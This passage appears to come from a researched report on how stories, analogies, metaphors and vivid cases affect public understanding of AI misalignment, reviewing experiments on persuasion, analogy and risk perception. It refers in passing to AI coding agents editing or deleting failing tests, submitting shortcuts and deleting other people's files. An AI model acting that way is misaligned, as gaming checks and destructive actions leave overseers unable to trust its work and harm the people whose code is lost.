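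Transportation, or absorption in a story, also has less support as the explanation than its prominence might suggest. Oschatz and Marker examined studies that had measured it and found that stories absorbed people more than other messages did, but that this accounted for only a small part of the stories' persuasive advantage. The estimated effect was 0.01 through transportation and 0.13 by other routes. These estimates are rough because few studies had measured transportation, but they suggest that a more gripping story may not be much more convincing.

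Individual results also vary a good deal around the averages. Oschatz and Marker estimate that almost two thirds of the variation in immediate effects reflects real differences between studies and outcomes rather than chance. The average of 0.14 therefore poorly predicts the effect of any particular story.

None of these averages measures understanding as this report defines it. Rahmani and colleagues excluded studies of classroom learning and counted an effect as positive when people moved toward the story's message, whether or not the message was true. One study in their sample tested whether conspiracy-themed fiction leads people to endorse conspiracy theories, so a large "belief" effect there would mean the audience had become more misinformed.

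### Whether the effects last

Two experiments that measured a story's effects after a delay reached opposite results.

Appel and Richter had German participants read a 19-page story called *The Kidnapping*, in which a radical group seems to abduct a student, but friends and family turn out to have staged it. The characters make 16 claims about the world, eight true and eight false, including one about whether exercise strengthens or weakens the heart and lungs. Of the 58 people who read this story, half rated statements about these claims straight away and half two weeks later. A control group of 23 read part of an unrelated novel.

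Reading the false claims lowered people's acceptance of the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. The true claims made no detectable difference, probably because most people already believed them.

Psychologists call this kind of growth a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter suggest that readers at first discount a claim because they know it comes from fiction, but two weeks later they remember the claim and have forgotten its source. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it directly. The apparent growth also comes from comparing two separate groups of 29 people rather than testing the same people twice, so a larger replication would be valuable.

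Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, found the opposite when they tested climate fiction. The participants were Americans whose views on global warming were "concerned" or "cautious" under a well-known classification. Some read a dystopian story, "The Tamarisk Hunter" by Paolo Bacigalupi, and others read a realist one, "In-Flight Entertainment" by Helen Simpson. The study's lead author wrote in Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* that the control group read a story by David Foster Wallace and that the effects were small to medium.

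Right after reading, people who read either climate story worried more about global warming and considered it more important. They also became more likely to expect disasters, poverty and harm to themselves and to future generations. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports that when the researchers contacted the same people a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. Most of the change had gone, though an effect too small for the study to detect may have remained.

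Both results may be right, because the experiments measured different things. In the two weeks after reading a story, few people hear anything about whether exercise weakens the lungs, so nothing contradicts the false claim. Climate change is constantly in the news, and a month of other messages can easily outweigh one short story. Worry may also depend on a passing mood, unlike memory of a fact.

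Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies that tested people both immediately and later, up to six months after a single message. The advantage of stories over other messages was 0.14 at first and 0.16 later. The advantage would stay the same if the effects of both kinds of message faded at the same rate, which Oschatz and Marker think happened, so this result doesn't prove that stories have lasting effects. They also found that the advantage shrank by 0.002 for each extra day of delay, which they describe as close to zero. Over two months, though, that would add up to 0.12, most of the average advantage.

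Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 in immediate tests and 0.20 in tests held at least a week later. The two averages come from different studies, so little can be learned from comparing them about how quickly effects fade. When researchers tested at both times in the same study, the effect almost always declined, though it sometimes lasted for more than a year.

The evidence makes it safer to assume that a story's effects on worry and attitudes fade. A story that frightens people about AI in March will probably have lost much of its influence by May unless they encounter the subject again. The sleeper effect is a reason to be careful with incidental facts, which readers may retain after the fear has gone.

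Conversations may have more durable effects than stories people read or watch alone. Rahmani and colleagues cite field and survey experiments, published by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in 2023, on which uses of stories durably reduce prejudice. The results supported "perspective-getting", their term for hearing about the experiences of someone from another group.

A conversation differs from a video in ways that might matter. The speaker can answer objections, and the listener can reply with a story of their own, which takes more thought than watching. A conversation also reaches only one person at a time, so reaching many people costs far more than it would with an online video. It is unclear whether the method would transfer from prejudice to misalignment. Hearing how a stranger has been treated may change how someone feels about a whole group of people, but misalignment has no equivalent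 group to sympathize with. The closest equivalent might be a programmer describing how an agent deleted their tests.

### False facts learned from fiction

Appel and Richter describe an earlier experiment by Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, who used the original version of *The Kidnapping*. Its characters made false claims, such as that most mental illness is contagious. Readers who had read a false claim later took longer to judge whether a related statement was true. The story may not have convinced them, but it made a familiar fact harder to confirm.

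Part of the problem is that people forget where they learned something. Appel and Richter cite work by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues, who found that readers can usually trace a claim to a story shortly after reading it, but do so less accurately after a delay, such as a week. By then, a reader may remember the claim that AI systems hide their plans from programmers but forget that it came from a thriller.

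Green and Brock's experiments suggest that a warning label at the top of the page does little to reduce a story's influence. The podcast Opinion Science cites 2011 research by Melanie Green and John Donahue as showing that stories remain persuasive even after people learn they are untrue.

A habit of careful thinking doesn't seem to help much either. Appel and Richter found that the participants who most enjoyed demanding thought were just as susceptible to the false claims as other participants. Familiarity with the subject might offer some protection. In one experiment, students were less persuaded by a story set at their own university, but later experiments did not find the same effect.

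The timing of a warning may matter. Appel and Richter predict that the sleeper effect would disappear if people were reminded of the source just before making a judgement, but they did not test this. Such a reminder would be hard to arrange outside a laboratory, where nobody knows when a reader will next have to form an opinion about AI. A disclaimer saying that real AI systems don't hold grudges is therefore a poor remedy for a plot that depends on a grudge. It is safer to give the machine a realistic reason for what it does.

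### Stories about events that have not happened

AI agents have edited tests and deleted other people's files, but most stories about misalignment end in disasters that have not happened. That does not necessarily make the stories less persuasive. In the climate-fiction experiment, the dystopian story and the realist one had similar effects, even though readers of the dystopia knew its world was imaginary.

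Concern for future generations may do little to increase support for policy. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from the future, sent by either an unspecified person or the parent's own child, grown older. Both kinds of letter increased empathic concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. The comparison group also read about climate change, so the experiment shows only that the letters had no clear advantage over the report on these two outcomes.

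Readers of a story about AI also have less knowledge to check it against. Appel and Richter's participants had heard all their lives that exercise is healthy, and a few lines of dialogue still shifted their answers. Few people know as much about how training shapes an AI system, so readers may accept a false explanation of its behaviour with very little resistance, and years could pass before events contradict it.

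Misalignment is also hard to portray accurately in a story because narrative deals in what the psychologist Jerome Bruner, quoted by Green and Brock, called "human or human-like intention and action". A writer who makes an AI system the main character will be tempted to give it a motive that readers recognize, such as anger or ambition. The writer could instead make the programmer the main character and have readers follow the search for the fault in the scoring. The story would still have suspense and someone to identify with, and the programmer would discover the actual cause. None of the experiments described here tested whether readers of such a story would understand misalignment better, or find it as absorbing as one about a machine that wants revenge.

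## Experiments on analogies and metaphors

An analogy lets readers predict what an unfamiliar system will do from what a familiar thing would do, whereas a story only shows them what one machine did. Analogies can therefore help explain systems that nobody can see into, but a poor one can lead people to wrong answers on questions its author never considered. Psychologists have studied such errors in students learning about electricity and medicine. They have also tested whether a single metaphorical word, such as "beast" for crime, changes which policies people prefer.

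### How an analogy carries over relations

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the most influential theory of how people understand analogies. Her theory holds that the same rules apply to an analogy on any subject, because the rules depend on how a person's knowledge is organized rather than on what it is about.

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, explain these rules with the comparison between a hydrogen atom and the solar system. A person who hears it first matches the objects, pairing the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. The person then takes a relation that holds between the sun and a planet and assumes that it also holds between their partners:

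attracts(sun, planet) → attracts(nucleus, electron)

An analogy does not carry over the properties of individual objects. The sun is yellow and hot, but someone who objects that the nucleus is neither has missed the point of comparing an atom to the solar system. If an astronomer said that a distant star system was just like ours, however, it would be fair to object that its star was not yellow, because the astronomer was claiming literal similarity.

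People also leave out some relations when they draw an analogy. The sun is both more massive and hotter than its planets, but only the difference in mass helps explain which body revolves around which. Gentner and Gentner expect people to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one, and to drop isolated facts. They call this preference systematicity.

When someone carries a relation over from an analogy, it is only a guess that they have to check against what they know about the target. Suppose a writer compares training an AI system to training a dog. Readers can match the trainer with the developers and the treat with the score, then infer that high-scoring behaviour will become more common. They will ignore the dog's tail, which is irrelevant to the comparison. But some readers may also infer that the AI system, like a dog, is fond of its owner, and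 most members of the public, unlike engineers, don't know enough about AI systems to check that guess.

### Water, crowds and electric circuits

Gentner and Gentner tested the theory on electricity, which is invisible but which almost everyone knows a little about. People commonly picture an electric current as either flowing water or a moving crowd. If they reason with these pictures and don't just borrow the vocabulary, each picture should make some problems easy and others hard.

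In a simple circuit, a battery drives current through a resistor, which impedes it. The current equals the battery's voltage divided by the resistance (Ohm's law). The problems were to predict how the current would change if a second battery or resistor were added, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

| Circuit | Current, compared with one battery and one resistor | Picture that should help |
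|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Doubles | Either |
| Two batteries in parallel | Stays the same | Flowing water |
| Two resistors in series | Halves | Either |
| Two resistors in parallel | Doubles | Moving crowd |

The series circuits, unlike the parallel ones, fit the simple intuition that more push means more flow and more obstacles mean less. In the water analogy, a battery is a reservoir, and the pressure depends on the height of the water. Stacking two reservoirs doubles the height, while placing them side by side leaves it unchanged, which matches how batteries behave. But a resistor becomes a narrow stretch of pipe, and people tend to think of two narrow stretches as two obstacles, however they are arranged.

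In the crowd analogy for electricity, a resistor is a gate. Two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one, so it is easy to see that two resistors in parallel let through more current than one. But nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery.

Gentner and Gentner interviewed one person who first compared electric current to water and wrongly predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the interviewer suggested comparing it to a crowd instead, the person quickly reached the right answer, reasoning that "there are two gates instead of one".

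For their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner gave the four problems to 36 high school and college students who knew little physics, then asked them how they had pictured electricity. They analysed only the 15 who had used one picture throughout, seven of whom had thought of a fluid and eight of moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse.

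This result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Gentner and Gentner report it as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 4.53 is just below 4.67, the usual threshold for a sample of that size. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so some other difference between the groups might explain their answers.

A second experiment avoided the problem of choice by teaching each of 18 students a single analogy. Seven learned to think of current as a crowd of mice, urged on by a loudspeaker and squeezing through gates. The others learned to think of it as water driven by either a pump or a reservoir. In 93% of their answers, the mouse group said that current with parallel resistors would be at least as great as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. This is a generous standard, since the current doubles. In a separate task where only "greater"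 counted as correct, the mouse group was right 71% of the time, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%, but with so few students these differences could be due to chance.

The prediction about batteries failed. Students who had learned about reservoirs did no better on parallel batteries than the others, and on one measure the mouse group beat them. Gentner and Gentner then found that the reservoir group did not understand reservoirs, answering only 35% of questions about the flow of water correctly. In later interviews, even college-educated people imagined that water leaves its source strongly and weakens along the pipe, and they made the same mistake about electric current.

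This explanation for the failed prediction is convenient and needs its own test, but it is plausible. It matters to anyone who writes about AI because an analogy can only carry over what the reader already believes about the source. A reader who thinks dogs chew shoes out of spite will take the comparison with dog training as a warning about spiteful machines.

People also miss useful analogies they could have found on their own. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reviews research suggesting that a well-understood earlier case can greatly increase insight into a new one, but that people often fail to recall such a case stored in their memory. The cases they do recall tend to resemble the new one on the surface rather than in their underlying relations. Gentner notes that other researchers later disputed these generalizations. If the generalizations hold, a reader who hears about a misbehaving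 robot is more likely to think of another robot than of a badly designed bonus scheme, although the bonus scheme may explain more.

### Medical students misled by a single analogy

Analogies can mislead students even when their teachers know the subject well. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes eight ways analogies misled medical students. The researchers noticed these while questioning students at length about the heart, blood and muscles.

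Teachers often compare blood vessels to household plumbing. In rigid pipes under steady pressure, the only important obstacle to flow is resistance, which depends mostly on how narrow the pipe is. Blood vessels stretch, and the heart has to set the blood moving again at every beat, so two further forces oppose the flow. The students knew that blood vessels are not rigid, and most had been taught the full account. They still ignored these two forces or explained them as forms of resistance, for example by saying that stretchiness matters because it changes the width of the vessel.

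A failing heart enlarges because it is failing, and the original fault lies in the processes that activate the muscle. Students often picture such a heart as a saggy, overstretched balloon, and so reverse the cause and effect. The balloon matches the heart's appearance, since both are large and weak, but students also use it to explain the failure. They conclude that stretching ruined the heart because stretching ruined the balloon.

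Comparisons for AI can go wrong in the same way. A writer might compare a coding agent that deletes failing tests to a schoolboy who hides a bad report from his parents. The outward behaviour is quite similar, but the boy hides the report because he fears punishment, and a reader with no other explanation for the agent's behaviour may assume that the agent fears punishment too.

A technical term can also mislead people if it has an everyday meaning. Doctors call the stretchiness of a blood vessel its "compliance". Some students took the word to mean that the vessel surrenders to the rush of blood, or that it obeys orders from the nervous system. "Reward" may mislead people in a similar way in discussions of AI, because most people think of a reward as something one enjoys, whereas engineers mean a number used in training.

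Spiro and colleagues give no figures for how common these errors were, and they had no comparison group of students who learned without analogies. Some students might have made the same mistakes anyway, because the heart is hard to understand. But the plumbing and balloon errors follow closely from the features of plumbing and balloons, so the analogies are a likely cause.

Spiro and colleagues recommend telling students where an analogy fails, but they think warnings alone do little because students eventually forget the warning and keep the analogy. They therefore add further analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in an earlier one. Labels on fiction seem to have a weakness similar to that of the warnings.

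Spiro and colleagues' main example is muscle fibre, which contracts when many tiny arms pull on neighbouring filaments. Students usually learn to picture a rowing crew, with the oars as the arms. This picture shows the anatomy well but wrongly suggests that the arms all pull at once and in one direction. They first split the crew into two halves that row towards each other. They add a turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that draws two rods together, to show that the arms pull on something solid and that the fibre can shorten only so far. A woven finger trap, which tightens when pulled, shows that the fibre can also stretch only so far. Finally, they picture a galley where someone calls out the numbers of the rowers who should pull, since the arms do not all work at once. Students combine these pictures into one image and focus on whichever part suits the question.

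The method sounds laborious, but Spiro and colleagues considered it effective and easy to manage after trying it informally. They had not yet completed any formal tests when they described it.

Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more accepting of imperfect analogies. They discuss a lesson that compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens do not reproduce by dividing, as cells do, but the comparison highlights the most important relations and leaves out distracting detail. They argue that it can still be valuable if the teacher recognizes its shortcomings, and that a perfect source for an analogy is often impossible to find.

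The two positions differ less than they seem to. Spiro and colleagues were concerned with future doctors, who must eventually understand the heart correctly, and they accept simpler teaching for people who won't study the subject further. Most newspaper readers will never study machine learning, so an explainer can leave out a great deal. But leaving out the cause of the AI's behaviour is risky if readers will use the analogy to choose a remedy. Someone who believes that stretching causes heart failure, for example, will look for a way to prevent the stretching.

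### Crime as a beast or a virus

Politicians and journalists seldom explain their metaphors in such detail. They may simply call crime a plague or a drug policy a war. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether such passing metaphors also affect how people reason.

They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. People wanted to find the source of the virus, prevent its spread and educate residents, whereas they wanted to catch the beast and then cage or kill it.

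In the main experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other described it as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime statistics were the same in both. When the students wrote down what Addison should do, 74% of those who read the beast version mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The rest mainly proposed looking for root causes or making social reforms, such as better schools.

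In a second experiment, 253 adults online read reports that differed by only one word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Enforcement was proposed by 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus". In a third experiment, participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. Of these groups, 64% and 65% proposed enforcement, so merely having the word in mind was not enough to produce the difference.

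In two further experiments, participants said which aspect of the problem they would investigate. When the metaphor was in the opening sentence, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The groups did not reliably differ when the metaphor was in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the facts that follow it.

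Hardly anyone noticed this influence. When the students in the first experiment were asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% named the metaphor, and most of the others pointed to the statistics. Asking readers whether a comparison affected their opinion is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor still made a difference when participants chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. Other researchers then tried to reproduce this version of the experiment.

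### The failed replications and the reply

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) objected that the original experiments had no neutral text, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had made readers tougher on crime or the virus metaphor had made them gentler. They also pointed out that the version meant to have only one metaphorical word contained others, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which fit both a beast and a virus and might have strengthened the opening word's effect.

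Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a version that called crime a "problem". Half the participants read the original wording, and the other half read a text without the supporting metaphors. Everyone ranked five measures: street patrols, longer prison sentences, better education, jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch programmes. Each person's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement measures in their top two.

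The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Removing the supporting metaphors made no difference either. In the two experiments that also measured preferences beforehand, participants favoured enforcement more after reading, whichever version of the text they read. That shift is hard to interpret, because the earlier question was about large cities in general and the later one was about the city in the text.

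Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was how Steen and colleagues had classified neighbourhood watch. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had asked people to rate it on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100), and the average fell from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014. Ratings of the other four measures hardly changed.

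They then combined part of the largest replication with a new experiment, for a total of 876 people. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32% of people who had read about a virus and 20% of those who had read about a beast, a statistically significant difference. If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, the virus group favoured enforcement slightly more, the opposite of the original finding. If it counts as reform, the beast group favoured enforcement slightly more, as in the original finding, with 34.0% putting an enforcement measure first compared with 29.6% of the virus group. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, though it became significant in a statistical model that also included characteristics such as sex, age and political party.

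Thibodeau and Boroditsky's last experiment is more convincing because it left out the answer they had reclassified after seeing the data. Such a change invites suspicion, even when a new survey supports it. In the last experiment, they asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of those who read about crime as a beast and 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

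They also questioned whether "problem" is a neutral word, since replacing a metaphor removes the comparison but also changes how vivid and severe the sentence sounds. This is a fair point, although it makes it harder to say what a metaphor adds.

The effect may well exist, but it is much smaller than it first appeared. The gap between the beast and virus groups was 18 percentage points in the first experiment and less than 8 in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky originally wrote that a metaphor could divide people more than political party did. In the last experiment, however, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the metaphor groups.

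### Metaphorical words and broader framings

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments that compared a metaphorical text with a non-metaphorical one, so it left out the 2011 experiments on crime but kept the four by Steen and colleagues.

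The average effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. Metaphorical words, such as war terms used to describe the euro crisis, had an average effect of only 0.04. An experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so even the largest replication by Steen and colleagues could easily have missed it.

Brugman and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.22, for what they call metaphorical concepts, which are framings that treat a subject as if it were something else, with or without the matching vocabulary. For example, a report may treat an election as a military campaign by dwelling on the candidates' tactics, without using any words about war. Such a report differs from an ordinary one by much more than a single word, so some of the extra effect may come from its content rather than the comparison.

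Effects on beliefs averaged 0.29, while effects on attitudes, which included policy preferences, averaged 0.10. There was no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Stories and news articles about climate change also tend to change beliefs more easily than support for a policy. As in the pooled experiments on stories, a change in "belief", such as a judgement about who was to blame, does not show that people understood the subject better.

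Publication bias may have raised these averages a little. Experiments published in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations, conference papers and books, though this difference could be due to chance. Reported effects also tended to be larger in smaller experiments.

### The atmosphere as a bathtub

On science and education topics, including climate change, broad metaphorical framings had an average effect of 0.11, about half their effect on other subjects. Brugman and colleagues mention an experiment in which Corner and Pidgeon likened geo-engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, to a natural process to make the technology seem familiar and so more acceptable. The comparison gives readers a reason to feel at ease but does little to help them predict what the technology would do.

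Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub does help people predict carbon dioxide levels. The water is carbon dioxide, the tap is the emissions from burning fuel and clearing forests, and the drain is the oceans and plants that absorb some of the gas. The water keeps rising until the inflow falls to match the outflow. Picturing a tap that runs steadily faster than the drain makes it easier to see that carbon dioxide would keep building up even if emissions stopped growing, though it is natural to assume it would level off.

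The bathtub analogy can teach a reader that emissions have to fall a long way before the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere stops rising. The reader may still oppose a carbon tax, because the analogy doesn't cover what the cuts would cost or who should pay. An experiment on the analogy should therefore include one question about what happens to the level when emissions stay constant and a separate question about the tax.

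The bathtub analogy can also create a false belief. The quickest way to lower the water in a real bath is to pull out the plug, so someone might conclude that removing carbon dioxide from the air is just as easy. The experiments on electricity suggest also checking whether people reason correctly about the bath itself. Having used a bath may not be enough, since Gentner and Gentner's students had used taps all their lives and still misunderstood the flow of water.

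### The difference between a word and a worked analogy

Someone who calls crime a beast leaves readers to work out what corresponds to the beast's hunger or its cage, and most will not bother. A writer who explains the bathtub analogy says what each part stands for, which relation carries over and what follows from it. The writer can also say where the comparison stops, although Spiro and colleagues' experience suggests that many readers will forget that part.

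Researchers have mostly tested metaphors for their effect on opinions and worked analogies for their effect on understanding. In the crime experiments, they asked which policy people preferred, a question with no correct answer, whereas in the electricity experiments they asked what a circuit would do, so they could count mistakes. The small effects in Brugman and colleagues' analysis are therefore weak evidence against worked analogies, which may teach people a lot without changing their politics. But the direct evidence that worked analogies improve understanding comes from a few dozen students.

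A one-word metaphor for misaligned AI can suggest several relations. A headline that calls AI a dog could bring to mind an animal that learns tricks for rewards or one that might suddenly bite. The writer can make the intended comparison clear by describing a dog whose owner wants it to stop jumping up at visitors and gives it a biscuit each time it gets down. The dog learns to jump up first so that it can earn the biscuit by getting down. The owner wanted a dog that stays on the floor but rewarded getting down, much as developers may want working code but reward passing tests. Changing what earns the biscuit might help, but scolding the dog for disloyalty would not.

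## Experiments on vivid cases, single victims and fear

Comparing an AI agent to a badly trained dog may help people understand why the agent edits tests, but not how often agents do so. People tend to judge frequency from the cases they remember, and news reports and campaigns supply many of those. Psychologists have tested how single cases affect estimates of risk, whether a named victim attracts more help than a statistic, and whether frightening messages persuade people or put them off. Some well-known findings, including one that AI campaigners rely on, have held up poorly when other researchers repeated the experiments.

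### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. For example, someone might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. The shortcut often works, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

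Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words like "kitchen" than words like "make". Of the 152 people, 105 wrongly chose first place for most of the letters. In a similar experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

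In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, which had either 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group recalled an average of 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. A second group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names.

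News coverage may distort judgements of risk in the same way. The Read the Sequences essay *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought that homicide was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders than suicides.

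The news covers an agent that breaks out of a test but not millions of uneventful coding sessions, so readers may overestimate how often agents do dramatic things. They may also underestimate duller failures. For example, one agent that Gabor and colleagues tested submitted rough shortcuts far more often than it altered tests.

Expectations can also distort what people learn from a set of cases. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Chapman and Chapman, who showed participants drawings and diagnoses for several fictional psychiatric patients. People associate suspicion with eyes, and the participants greatly overestimated how often the suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. Similar errors persisted even when the true relationship was the opposite of what participants expected. A reader who expects machines to be hostile might likewise read ten reports of misbehaving agents and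 remember hostility in most of them.

### Quoted cases and stated rates

News articles often give a base rate (how often something happens overall) and then describe a few cases. The communication researchers Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius call the effect of these cases on readers "exemplification". In a typical experiment, all participants read the same base rate, but each group reads a different mix of cases. Readers' estimates of the overall rate tend to follow the mix of cases, even though a few cases picked by a journalist are poor evidence of that rate.

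In an invented example, an article reports that a coding agent cheated in 40 of 1,000 test runs, or 4%. It then describes five runs. In one version the agent cheats in four of the five (80%), and in the other it cheats in one (20%). Suppose readers combine the two kinds of information like this, where *w* is the weight they give to the cases:

estimate = *w* × (share of cases with cheating) + (1 − *w*) × (stated rate)

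If *w* is 0.25, readers of the first version will estimate that the agent cheats in 23% of runs, and readers of the second version will estimate 8%. The first group overestimates the rate almost sixfold, even though both groups give the stated rate three times as much weight as the cases. If *w* is 0.75, so that the cases outweigh the stated rate, the first group's estimate will be 61%.

Every sentence in both versions could be true. To make the cases match the rate, a journalist would have to describe 24 honest runs for each dishonest one, and few people would read that. It is more practical to say that the four cases come from the 40 failures and that the other 960 runs showed no cheating, though readers may not remember the figures. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that stories come to mind more easily than statistics, which could bias people's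 beliefs even when accurate figures are available.

Some campaigners see this bias as an opportunity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend stories of present-day harm from AI because such cases make the issue more prominent, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that the bias can make people overestimate how common a harm is. A campaign could therefore raise concern while leaving people less accurately informed.

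### When anecdotes persuade more than statistics

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more. Statistics were more persuasive when emotional engagement was low, and anecdotes were more persuasive when it was high, for example because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected people personally.

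Either anecdotes or statistics could be more persuasive about misalignment, depending on the example. Human extinction is a severe threat that would affect the reader, so an anecdote should work best, but no one has a true one. An AI that edits tests at a software firm is a minor problem for someone else, so a statistic may be more persuasive, even though there are plenty of true anecdotes. A writer who uses the minor incident to illustrate the severe threat has to explain how the two are connected, and the anecdote may persuade readers even if that explanation is wrong.

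The advantage may also depend on the outcome measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, by Zebregs and colleagues, linked statistics to beliefs and narratives to intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), another meta-analysis, found that narratives increased both intentions to act and perceptions of risk, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances. The two results are compatible if perceived risk is partly a feeling rather than purely a belief.

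Persuasion and accuracy are separate measures here, as in the pooled experiments on stories. If the true cheating rate is 4% and an anecdote moves readers' estimate from 1% to 30%, it has persuaded them but made their estimate worse. Someone who wants readers to judge the risk correctly should compare their answers with the true rate as well as with a control group's answers.

### Vividness by itself

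Unlike a statistic, an anecdote usually has a person in it, a sequence of events and an implied cause, so to test vividness alone, researchers have to present the same information in a vivid form and a dull one. For example, the dull version could be "The agent changed an expected value in a test file" and the vivid version "At 2:14 in the morning the agent opened the test file, deleted 400 and typed 375".

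Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1982 and found little evidence that wording like the second sentence's persuades more people. Case histories did often influence people more than statistics, but for the reasons above, that comparison does not isolate the effect of vividness. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter more when messages compete for attention, as headlines do when someone scrolls through the news.

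Later pooled results do not show a consistent advantage for more vivid media. In *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of frightening messages, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) found an average effect of 0.36 for text and 0.20 for pictures or video. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect pictures to work better. But in the health experiments pooled by Shen and colleagues, audio and video stories worked better than printed ones. Neither comparison isolates vividness, because the different media were tested in separate studies with different messages.

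In an explainer about misalignment, which details are vivid may matter more than how vivid they are. A description of the scoreboard that gave the agent full marks for a broken program is easy to picture and helps a reader work out what went wrong. Setting the deletion at night in an empty office would also be easy to picture, and would make the deletion memorable, but it wouldn't help the reader understand the failure.

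### One victim or many

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to people described only by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), one of the best-known studies of the effect, argues that people choose whom to help intuitively, and that a single identified person arouses more sympathy than statistics do.

Small and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by teaching people about it. People who had learned about the bias gave less to an identified victim but no more to statistical victims, so total giving fell.

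A named victim differs from a statistic in more than vividness. For instance, the named person has already been harmed, whereas a statistic may describe a risk to people nobody can yet identify. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes of the effect, so even a reliable effect would not show that vivid description was responsible.

The effect now looks very small at best. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.10. Maier and colleagues then repeated the work of Small and colleagues and found no effect. They estimated that the type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 0.3%, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. For two groups of equal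 size, the upper limit corresponds to an effect size of about 0.11. The replication therefore rules out a large effect but is only just compatible with Lee and Feeley's average.

A second replication also failed. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2005 experiment in which Kogut and Ritov found that identifying a victim increased help only when there was a single victim. Majumder and colleagues tested 2,003 Americans online and published their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

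There is therefore little reason to expect that naming one programmer whose work an AI agent deleted will greatly increase support for a law. Most of this research measured help for the victim, and someone might compensate the programmer without wanting inspections of AI developers. Naming a person can still make an account easier to follow, but these experiments did not test that.

### Fear and what people can do about it

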